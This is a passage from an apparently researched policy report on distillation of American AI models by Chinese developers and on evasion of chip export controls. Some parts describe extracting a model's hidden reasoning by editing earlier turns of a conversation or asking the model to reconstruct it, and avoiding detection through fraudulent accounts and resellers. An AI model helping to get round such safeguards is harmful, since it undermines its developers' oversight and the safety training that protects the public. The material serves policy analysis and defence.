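The inner sum covers the whole vocabulary. Suppose a teacher model completing a diagnosis gives "influenza" a 60% chance and "pneumonia" 30%, then writes "influenza". The text shows only the chosen word, whereas the probabilities also show that pneumonia was a serious possibility. The researcher Nathan Lambert points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that commercial services do not give customers the information this method needs. A rival therefore has to work from the text alone.

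The answers are cheap to buy. At an illustrative price of $15 per million tokens, 10 billion tokens of answers cost 10,000 × $15 = $150,000. If the filter keeps only a quarter of the answers, 10 billion usable tokens cost $600,000, which is less than 1% of the $78 million that OpenAI reportedly spent on training GPT-4. But the rival also has to train its own base model before it can use the answers.

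### What transfers and what does not

DeepSeek tested the method on its own reasoning model, R1. It used about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens, to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares their scores on competition mathematics (AIME), a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA):

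| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student nearly matched its teacher on MATH but fell far behind on the science questions. Methods for solving familiar kinds of problems seem to transfer better than broad factual knowledge, probably because a small model can store fewer facts and no set of answers contains all of the teacher's knowledge.

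Imitation also cannot replace reinforcement learning, because another model's attempts do not reveal the student's own mistakes. But it can raise the student's success rate enough for reinforcement learning to get started. A student that solves a hard task once in 10,000 attempts has about a 1% chance of succeeding even once in 100 attempts, so there is usually nothing to reward. If imitation raises its success rate to 5%, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is over 99%.

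Beren (2026), a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, writes in the essay *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that even this start is optional. He notes that DeepSeek also trained a version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, without any starting examples of reasoning. This was less efficient and the result was somewhat odd, but it worked.

Using the answers well also takes skill. Lambert writes that training on a particular teacher's answers sometimes makes a student worse, for reasons researchers do not fully understand. He adds, in *How distillation is used today*, that the best teacher is often a smaller model rather than the most capable one. An experienced laboratory will therefore get more from the same answers than a beginner will, just as it would from stolen documents.

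A student model trained only on its teacher's helpful answers does not learn which requests the teacher would refuse, so the teacher's safety training may not transfer. Anthropic considers this a national security risk, because the student might help with weapons or hacking when its teacher would not. The risk depends on whether the student's developer adds its own safety training.

### What the developers have reported

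In February 2026, three American developers said that others had distilled their models. The Express Tribune (2026) reported that OpenAI told lawmakers Chinese companies were trying to "free-ride" on its work. Google described one campaign of 100,000 queries to its Gemini models, according to Lawfare. Anthropic gave the most detail, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

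In June, Anthropic made a larger accusation against Alibaba in a letter to two senators. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, Anthropic dated that campaign to between 22 April and 5 June. Most of the companies wanted Claude's skill at agentic work, meaning tasks that a model carries out in many steps with software tools:

| Company | Exchanges | Accounts | Abilities sought |
|---|---|---|---|
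| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Not given separately | Reasoning, grading other answers, politically safe replies |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds | Agentic work, coding, data analysis, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Not given separately | Agentic coding, use of tools |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | Software engineering, agentic reasoning |

Anthropic says it identified the first three companies with high confidence from network addresses, the technical data attached to requests and, in some cases, reports from other firms. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved almost half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

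These details make the accusations credible, but Anthropic has only described its evidence, not published the records. It also has a commercial interest, because Chinese models compete with Claude at lower prices, and it used the disclosure to argue for export controls on chips.

### The September 2026 advisory

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory containing the US government's most detailed accusation so far. The agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, over millions of exchanges, since at least late 2024.

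The companies allegedly reached the models through the developers' own services, cloud providers and middlemen who removed identifying information. They also shared premium subscriptions among teams and used "transfer stations", unofficial resellers that hide customers' locations. The agencies recommend that developers watch for suspicious patterns of use, subtly alter the answers their models give suspected distillers, and share information with one another.

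The agencies go further than Anthropic did by calling distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' model development. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But measuring how much distillation contributed to a model requires more than scale alone. It requires a comparison with the company's other training data, or with a similar model trained without the answers, and the advisory contains neither. The agencies' description fits DeepSeek especially poorly. Lambert thinks the 150,000 exchanges Anthropic reported were too few to have more than a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model, though DeepSeek may have used other developers' models more heavily.

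The agencies also call DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data, but they do not estimate that cost. At $15 per million tokens, 10 billion tokens would add $150,000, or less than 3%. The stronger complaint is that DeepSeek benefited from research that American developers had paid for, and the price of an answer does not include the cost of that research.

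### Dates that do not match

The agencies list 12 American models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. Most of the listed models did not exist then. DeepSeek kept updating both, however, so a later version could have used some of them:

| Model on the list | Release | Earliest DeepSeek version likely to have used it |
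|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-4o | March 2023 and May 2024 | The original V3 and R1 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3 update of March 2025 or R1 update of May 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 | R1 update of May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.2, autumn 2025 |
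| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2, final version of December 2025 |

The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", are not names OpenAI used. They may refer to GPT-4.1 mini and nano, which came out in April 2025.

Later versions can therefore explain the list for V3, if "V3" includes V3.1 and V3.2, but not for R1, which DeepSeek last updated on 28 May 2025, six days after Claude Sonnet 4 came out. DeepSeek also could not have distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025. The agencies probably combined evidence about several DeepSeek models under the two best-known names.

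The list offers little on the original R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous. It omits OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, o1, which would have been the obvious teacher. The omission is surprising because OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of extracting its models' hidden reasoning.

Moonshot's entry has problems too. It includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI lets anyone download and adapt, so Moonshot did not need a false account to learn from it. The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, had made the same accusation in July (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably came out too late to have affected Kimi K3. Other researchers pointed to the lack of evidence for the accusation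 (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

There is good evidence that Chinese developers distil American models, but much weaker evidence for the agencies' claim that they depend on distillation. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output to train Chinese ones (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). The Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, found Chinese papers on distilling reasoning and on avoiding detection, many by researchers with military or defence industry ties.

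### The Chinese replies

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. Its spokesperson described distillation as a neutral and common technique and said some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry dismissed the claims as smears.

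The comparison with American companies is weaker than it sounds because Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, so an American company can usually distil one without creating a false account. The ministry did not address the alleged account fraud.

None of the six companies answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In 2025, when *Nature* reviewed its paper, DeepSeek had replied to the earlier accusation about R1. It told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but accepted that its base model had probably been trained on AI-written text from the web.

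The agencies say the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that this is an inference. Even if the government knew about the campaigns, it may not have directed them.

### How much distillation contributes

Lambert estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax obtained 150–400 billion tokens from Claude, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That much data could noticeably improve the later stages of a model's training. Olmo 3, an American open model he helped build, used a dataset of only about 20 billion tokens for one of those stages. He still doubts that distillation was crucial to the Chinese models, and he thinks it matters less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. He expects it to help most when a laboratory enters a field in which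 it has no training data.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, thinks distillation matters more. It tentatively concludes that a company with a tenth of its competitors' computing power could use distillation to make up for much of that gap, but probably not all of it. The evidence is patchy. The distilled Qwen models matched the science scores of models whose initial training needed several times more computing power, and the saving was far larger on mathematics. But a company can tune a model to do well on particular tests, so such savings may not extend to the model's general ability.

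Beren thinks Chinese progress would not slow much without American models to learn from, because Chinese developers could pay their own experts to write training examples. They prefer to distil because it is faster and cheaper. Beren and Lambert both work with organisations that train on other models' output, so they have an interest in keeping the practice acceptable, just as Anthropic has an interest in restricting it.

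Chinese developers also differ in how much they need distillation. The blog Interconnected argues that independent laboratories distil because they lack good data, whereas laboratories inside large technology companies can use data from the parent company's other products. When Interconnected made this argument, Anthropic had not accused any of the large companies of distillation. Its later accusation against Alibaba weakens the argument, though Alibaba may still depend on distillation less than MiniMax does.

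Examining finished models does not settle whether one was trained on another's answers. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, a 2025 conference paper, measured how similar models' answers were and how often models misstated their own identity. Most well-known models showed strong signs of distillation, except Claude, Gemini and Doubao, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance. But similar answers can also result from training on the same web pages, which now contain a lot of AI-written text.

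### Is it theft?

The clearest legal claim against unauthorised distillation is breach of contract. Google Cloud calls the practice a form of intellectual property theft, but the rule it cites is in its terms of service. A developer can close an account for breaking its terms. Suing is harder when the customer gave a false name and keeps its money in China.

A model's ordinary answers are unlikely to qualify as trade secrets, because the developer sells them to the public. Reasoning that the developer deliberately hides is more likely to qualify, and obtaining it by deception could count as improper means. Copyright offers little protection, because American law requires a human author and developers' terms have usually given customers whatever rights exist in the answers.

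American export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation, as Osmonbekov (2026) noted in Fortune in June. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act provides for sanctions over trade secret theft, so using it against distillation would mean treating a chatbot's answers as trade secrets.

By late July, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would create a public list of offenders. 何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, reports two main objections. The bill relies heavily on breaches of terms of service, which companies write themselves and can change at any time. It could also let the government list a company on a competitor's word. Critics propose limiting the bill to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic copying, and publishing a summary of the evidence for each listing.

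That version would be better because it would leave alone the researchers and small companies that use distillation openly. Even Kratsios has called distillation a "vital part" of building open models, according to the research group LawAI. A more modest bipartisan bill would have the government's standards institute write guidance on countering distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). By mid-October, the government had not put any Chinese developer on its main trade blacklist for distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

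Many people find the developers' complaint hypocritical. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that writers, artists and news organisations are suing the same companies for training on their work without permission. Beren adds that Western developers "distil" human experts by paying them to write out their reasoning. His comparison overlooks that these experts agree to the work and are paid for it, unlike the authors who sued.

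One of those lawsuits suggests a consistent rule, which is to judge the training separately from how the material was obtained. In June 2025, a federal judge held that Anthropic could lawfully train on books it had bought, but not build a library from pirated copies. Anthropic later agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. By the same reasoning, the Chinese campaigns would be wrong for using false accounts, not for learning from the answers. This rule would not satisfy the developers, who also want to forbid competitors with honest accounts from distilling their models.

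### Defences and their cost to honest customers

Identity checks make fraudulent accounts harder to open. Anthropic tightened them in its programmes for educational users, security researchers and startups, because distillers had exploited those programmes most often. The checks burden students and new companies, who may have little paperwork. Checks on new customers also do little to stop resellers. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests, so closing it would also cut off people who were not distilling.

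Monitoring a single account reveals little. The campaign Anthropic attributes to Alibaba averaged about 1,150 exchanges per account over 45 days, or 26 a day, which a programmer could easily send. Developers have to link accounts through shared payment details, synchronised timing or thousands of similar prompts. This requires analysing customers' requests across accounts, which may worry businesses that use the model for confidential work. A company testing a model on thousands of similar questions can also look like a distiller.

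Developers can hide a model's reasoning and show only its answer. This removes some of the most useful training material, but customers can no longer check how the model reached its conclusion. Lambert notes that outside researchers had built on the reasoning Gemini displayed before Google hid it. Distillers have responded by asking models to reconstruct their reasoning. In October 2026, Anthropic stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which had been one way to extract the hidden reasoning. The same month, *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reported a flaw in OpenAI's handling of reasoning traces that could have made distillation cheaper.

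Altering the answers is the most troubling defence. The agencies suggest giving suspected distillers shallower reasoning, a different correct solution or a changed style, without telling them. Safety researchers would receive notice. The change is kept secret because a distiller who knew about it could switch accounts, but this also means an innocent customer would not know to complain.

Many honest customers could receive altered answers. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 belong to distillers, and its detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of honest accounts. It would flag 22,500 distillers and 99,750 honest customers, so about 82% of the altered answers would go to honest customers if all flagged accounts were equally active. Receiving a different correct solution would do them little harm, but shallower reasoning could harm someone relying on it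 for medical or engineering work. Developers should limit secret changes to those that leave the answer equally good, and suspend an account openly when the evidence is strong. Distillers may notice altered answers anyway, since the agencies say distillers already test for them.

A developer could also keep its best model out of rivals' reach by offering it only inside its own products or to selected customers. Lambert doubts that any leading laboratory will stop selling general access, because too much of its business depends on those sales.

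The tighter controls appear to have had some effect. On 26 November, The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported that blocks by OpenAI and Anthropic were helping to delay Chinese models, including Z.AI's GLM-5.5. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) gave a similar account, citing unnamed sources. New American limits on renting chips abroad had taken effect a week earlier, so nobody can yet say how much of the delay comes from the blocks. A Chinese developer that loses access to Claude can still download a strong open-weight model, such as Moonshot's Kimi, and collect as many answers for training as its own chips can produce.

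## Controls on AI chips, and how they are evaded

A Chinese developer needs thousands of advanced chips to make much use of an open-weight model or published research. Training GPT-4 took about 25,000 GPUs, according to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from CSIS, a Washington research organisation. The paper argues that American controls on chip sales are really about AI, not chips as such.

Chips are much easier to control than weights or training recipes, because a smuggler cannot copy them. Officials can count chips, compare the count with invoices, and look for the buildings and power lines that large numbers of chips need. A few governments can also regulate almost the whole supply, because Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips and TSMC makes them.

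### The American rules since 2022

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require licences for sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on both computing performance and the speed of their connections to other chips. It tightened the rules in October 2023 and extended them to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. The outgoing Biden administration announced a worldwide licensing system in January 2025, but the Trump administration said in May that it would not enforce it. In April 2025, the Commerce Department also restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. It lifted the restriction in July, and China then restricted H20 imports. In December 2025, the US government allowed sales of the much faster H200. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then replaced a presumption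 of refusal with case-by-case review and limited shipments of each product to half the quantity sold to American customers. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026. On 19 November, a new rule extended the controls to rented chips.

### Chips designed to fit the limits

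Some of the ways around these rules were legal. Once BIS publishes a threshold, a manufacturer knows how far it has to weaken a chip to keep selling it. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* explains that the 2022 rule restricted chips that exceeded both a limit on processing performance and one on connection speed, because training large models takes many powerful chips working together. Nvidia slowed the connections on its H100 and sold the result in China as the H800, which calculated just as fast. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. In October 2023, BIS dropped the connection test, which put the H800 off limits, and Nvidia replaced it with the H20.

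The H20 has about 15% of the H100's raw speed, but its fast memory makes it better suited to running a finished model than to training one. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the April 2025 restriction. Their combined raw speed equaled that of about 220,000 H100s, so the computing power of one H100 cost roughly $82,000. The servers in the largest smuggling indictment so far were worth $2.5 billion at the manufacturer's prices, and Epoch AI puts their computing power at 141,000 H100s, or about $17,700 each. Raw speed understates what an H20 can do, but even at double the manufacturer's price, the smuggled servers would have cost less than half as much as H20s for the same raw speed.

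### Smuggling through third countries

A smuggler needs a buyer that the seller will accept, usually a company with no obvious link to China. Hao Global, a Texas company, combined this approach with false shipping papers that disguised the goods and their destination. According to court documents that the Justice Department unsealed in December 2025, the company, its owner Alan Hao Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. More than $50 million in payments came from China. Hsu and the company pleaded guilty in October 2025, and Hsu faced up to ten years in prison. Based on the plea agreement, Epoch AI counts 1,776 H100s from this case as having reached China.

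The larger cases are still allegations. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling AI servers to China. They say that $2.5 billion worth of servers went to a front company, which could neither store nor use that many and passed most of them on. Grunewald writes that the servers reportedly went to OBON, a Bangkok firm. Running them would have required more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. A seller who compared those figures would have had good reason to refuse the order.

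Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 and could find only about 86,000 of them. Nvidia has since said that it identified "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026) recounts that Nvidia made Megaspeed an official cloud partner in November 2023, when Megaspeed had no customers and very little money. Less than a month earlier, the United States had banned AI chip sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it.

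Less is known about who ends up with the chips. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), an investigation for the American non-profit C4ADS, used Chinese government records, trade data and company records to trace likely routes, and found universities among the buyers.

### Estimates of how many chips got through

Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. It first added up the chips that prosecutors or journalists say smugglers diverted, which have the computing power of about 282,000 H100s. It then adjusted for allegations that may be wrong and for smuggling that nobody noticed. In simplified form:

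smuggled total = alleged chips × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

If half of the alleged chips reached China and 25% of smuggling comes to light, the smuggled total is 564,000 H100-equivalents. The total rises to 1.4 million if only 10% comes to light and falls to about 176,000 if 80% does. Epoch AI's central guess for this share is 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its simulations gave a median total of about 530,000.

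For the other estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each sells, which gave a median of about 700,000. Journalists can find these dealers because selling restricted chips is legal in China and the dealers want customers. Combining the two estimates gave a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China at the end of 2025.

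Two other groups have published estimates. CNAS (2025), a security research organisation in Washington, covered 2024, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended its figure to 2025. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, used customs records instead:

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
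| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Juniewicz | 2024–2025 | $3 billion of chips, through Malaysia only | Not given |

The first three estimates are not fully independent, because the two later ones borrowed from the CNAS model. Super Micro and Megaspeed account for almost 90% of the total in Epoch AI's list of allegations, though Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China.

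The customs records can point to smuggling even when no one is caught. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would produce this kind of gap, because smugglers have more reason to deceive Malaysian officials than Chinese ones. But trade figures also often disagree for innocent reasons, such as when goods only pass through a country on their way elsewhere.

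### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies can also rent chips that stay abroad. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its export rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Renting was therefore generally legal if neither the owner of the chips nor its parent company was based in China. Megaspeed rented chips in Southeast Asia to Alibaba on this basis. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

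Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and having them (Rogelberg, 2026, *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*). That is true for someone training a model, but the difference matters to governments because the owner of a rented chip can cut off the customer, while the US government cannot switch off a chip in China.

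### The rule of 19 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires an exporter to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a foreign data centre that will supply "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The bureau decides each application individually. A data centre that later starts serving such companies needs a licence at that point. One that was already serving them has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

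"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). For a single chip:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. The limit is therefore about 760 H100s, or roughly 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s, far below the 25,000 GPUs used for GPT-4. BIS counts linked data centres as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing the chips between buildings. A Chinese company might still rent a few hundred chips from each of many unconnected providers. It could serve its own customers that way, since each request needs only a few chips, but it would struggle to train a large model, because the chips used for training have to exchange data constantly.

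The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that an app shows its users. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. But the same chips can train language models, and a data centre operator may not be able to tell which of the two a customer is using them for.

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. BIS says it may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting their exports to the United States.

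BIS tightened a January 2025 rule for chip factories. Factories must presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless its designer is approved or other evidence shows otherwise. Designers from restricted countries now have fewer ways to overcome that presumption. The concern is that a Chinese company could order chips through a front company. In 2024, the research firm TechInsights found a processor made by TSMC inside a Huawei AI chip, although TSMC was not allowed to supply Huawei.

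| Who must check | What they must find out | How someone could get past the check |
|---|---|---|
| Chip exporters | Who owns the buyer, and whom its data centre will serve | A front company with a plausible business plan |
| Data centre operators | Where each large customer's ultimate parent is based | A reseller standing between the operator and the real user |
| Chip factories and packaging firms | Who designed the chip, and who controls the designer | A design firm with hidden Chinese owners |

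### Where enforcement is weak

All these checks depend on what companies know about their customers. In American export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot escape liability just by not asking. But it is hard to prove what a salesperson suspected, and every refused order costs the company money. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations sees Megaspeed as an example of the risk of leaving enforcement to private companies.

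The new licence requirement applies to exports, so it does not cover data centres in the United States. Rogelberg cites an estimate by the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research group, that these data centres supply about 13% of the American computing power that China uses remotely. Most of that share goes to ByteDance. The group expects ByteDance to be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 Blackwell chips by the end of 2026, though the number could be from 10,000 to 200,000. Some of those chips may serve TikTok's American users. Chinese companies probably prefer to rent outside the United States, because American agencies can monitor them more easily inside it.

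A Chinese-owned company in the United States can also buy the chips without a licence. One such company, Aivres, is an affiliate of the Chinese server maker Inspur and was a main supplier to Megaspeed. Konstantin Pilz, who founded the Center for Technology and Statecraft, expects smugglers facing the new licence requirements in Southeast Asia to move to Japan, Taiwan and Europe.

Congress could close some of these gaps. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, and senators from both parties back a Senate version, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* says the act is meant to bring some foreign use of computers in the United States under export law. McGuire expected Congress to pass three other measures by the end of 2026. One, the AI Overwatch Act, would write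 the ban on selling Blackwell chips to China into law for at least 18 months, so the administration could not lift it. Another, the MATCH Act, would ban exports of ASML's immersion DUV machines to China.

### Chips that report their location

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports that American policymakers increasingly favour chips that help regulators locate them. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require this feature.

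One method uses the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, it is at most 300 kilometres away (300,000 km per second × 0.002 seconds ÷ 2). A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, could not respond in less than 30 milliseconds. A slow response proves little, since a poor connection can also cause one, but a chip that never responds quickly enough would give inspectors a reason to visit. Without such a system, they have to find and count the chips in person, as Nvidia did at Megaspeed.

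Location checks would detect smuggling only after the chips had left the country. A smuggler could also disconnect the chips, though the owner would then have to explain why thousands of them had stopped responding. The checks would not reveal that a Chinese company was renting a chip that had stayed in Singapore. They would cover chips already sold only if the existing hardware could securely sign its replies to the checks.

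Foreign customers may also fear that Washington could use the same system to spy on them or shut their chips down. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security risks of this kind in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that its chips had such features. A design that only signs a number, and whose code is open to inspection, would address much of this concern.

### Have the controls slowed Chinese AI?

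The controls have probably greatly reduced the computing power available in China. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips provide about 3% of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's, which implies that China had about 9% of the world total at the end of 2025. American companies would have bought more chips than Chinese companies even without the controls, because they have spent more on AI. But Chinese buyers would be unlikely to pay smugglers up to twice the normal price if they could get enough good chips at home.

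Chinese developers have complained of chip shortages. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that chip bans were a bigger problem for the company than money. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in November 2026 that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses overseas chips entirely. If a laboratory's pace were proportional to its computing power, that would mean Moonshot gets about half of its computing power abroad.

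The gap between the two countries' models is much smaller than the gap in computing power. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The gap is wider in cybersecurity, at six to seven months according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

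These figures alone do not show that the controls failed, because nobody knows how large the gap would be if the controls did not exist. China has many excellent AI researchers, who might have caught up or taken the lead with unlimited access to Nvidia's chips.

Algorithmic progress helps laboratories that are behind, but it cannot by itself explain a gap as small as three months. If the computing power needed for a given result falls by a factor of 2.8 a year, a laboratory with a tenth of its rival's computing power would need about 2.2 years to match the rival's current model. Chinese laboratories must therefore also be catching up in other ways. Distillation may be one, and the use of smuggled and rented chips another. To the extent that the chips explain it, the small gap is evidence of poor enforcement and only weak evidence of what a well-enforced ban would achieve.

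Raschka's comparison also leaves out the stronger models that leading American companies have not released. It measures how good a model is, not how many copies its developer can run. After training, the number of chips a company has limits how many customers it can serve and how many AI agents it can use for its own research. So China could be three months behind in model quality and still do far less with its models.

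Critics argue that, in the longer term, the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking by sending Nvidia's customers to Huawei and other domestic suppliers, an objection they also raise against the EUV ban. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* similarly warned that the worldwide licensing system of January 2025 might help create a rival set of AI technologies led by China.

This effect is probably real, but Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* traces the goal of leading the world in every part of the chip supply chain to a 2014 policy. After Washington allowed H20 sales again, China restricted imports of the chip, so its chipmakers would have had some protection from Nvidia even without U.S. controls. The EUV ban, meanwhile, limits how many advanced chips those companies can make.

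Lifting the controls would immediately give Chinese developers more computing power and might weaken Chinese chipmakers years later. That would be a poor trade for the United States if the next few years of AI development matter most, but a more reasonable one if the competition lasts for decades.

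## Export controls on weights, software and expertise

Governments have tried to license the export of information as well as chips. The United States did so with encryption software in the 1990s and with model weights in 2025, and China proposed controls on AI technology in October 2026.

### When sharing information counts as an export

Showing a controlled file to a foreign employee in the United States is one kind of "deemed export", which counts as an export to that person's home country (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

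Suppose a Californian company designs chipmaking machines and needs a licence to send its design files to China. It hires an engineer who is a Chinese citizen on a work visa. If she opens the files at her desk, that counts as an export to China, even though nothing has left the building. Being able to open them doesn't count as an export, because BIS has said that potential access is not a release. In practice, the company has to get the licence before it gives her a password, since it can't control when she opens the files.

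Small changes to the facts change the result:

| What the company does with the files | How the rules treat it |
|---|---|
| Emails them to its office in Shanghai | Export to China, licence needed |
| Lets the engineer read them in California | Deemed export to China, licence needed |
| Lets a Chinese citizen with permanent US residence read them | Not an export |
| Lets a Chinese-born colleague who is now only a Canadian citizen read them | Deemed export to Canada, often no licence needed |
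| Stores an encrypted copy in Ireland and keeps the key | Generally not an export |
| Publishes them for anyone to read | Generally outside the rules |

The exemption for published information covers whatever the public can obtain and freely pass on. Much university research is also exempt if the researchers are free to publish it. A licence would achieve little once information is public, and requiring one before publication raises free-speech problems, as the government's controls on encryption did.

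### Encryption in the 1990s

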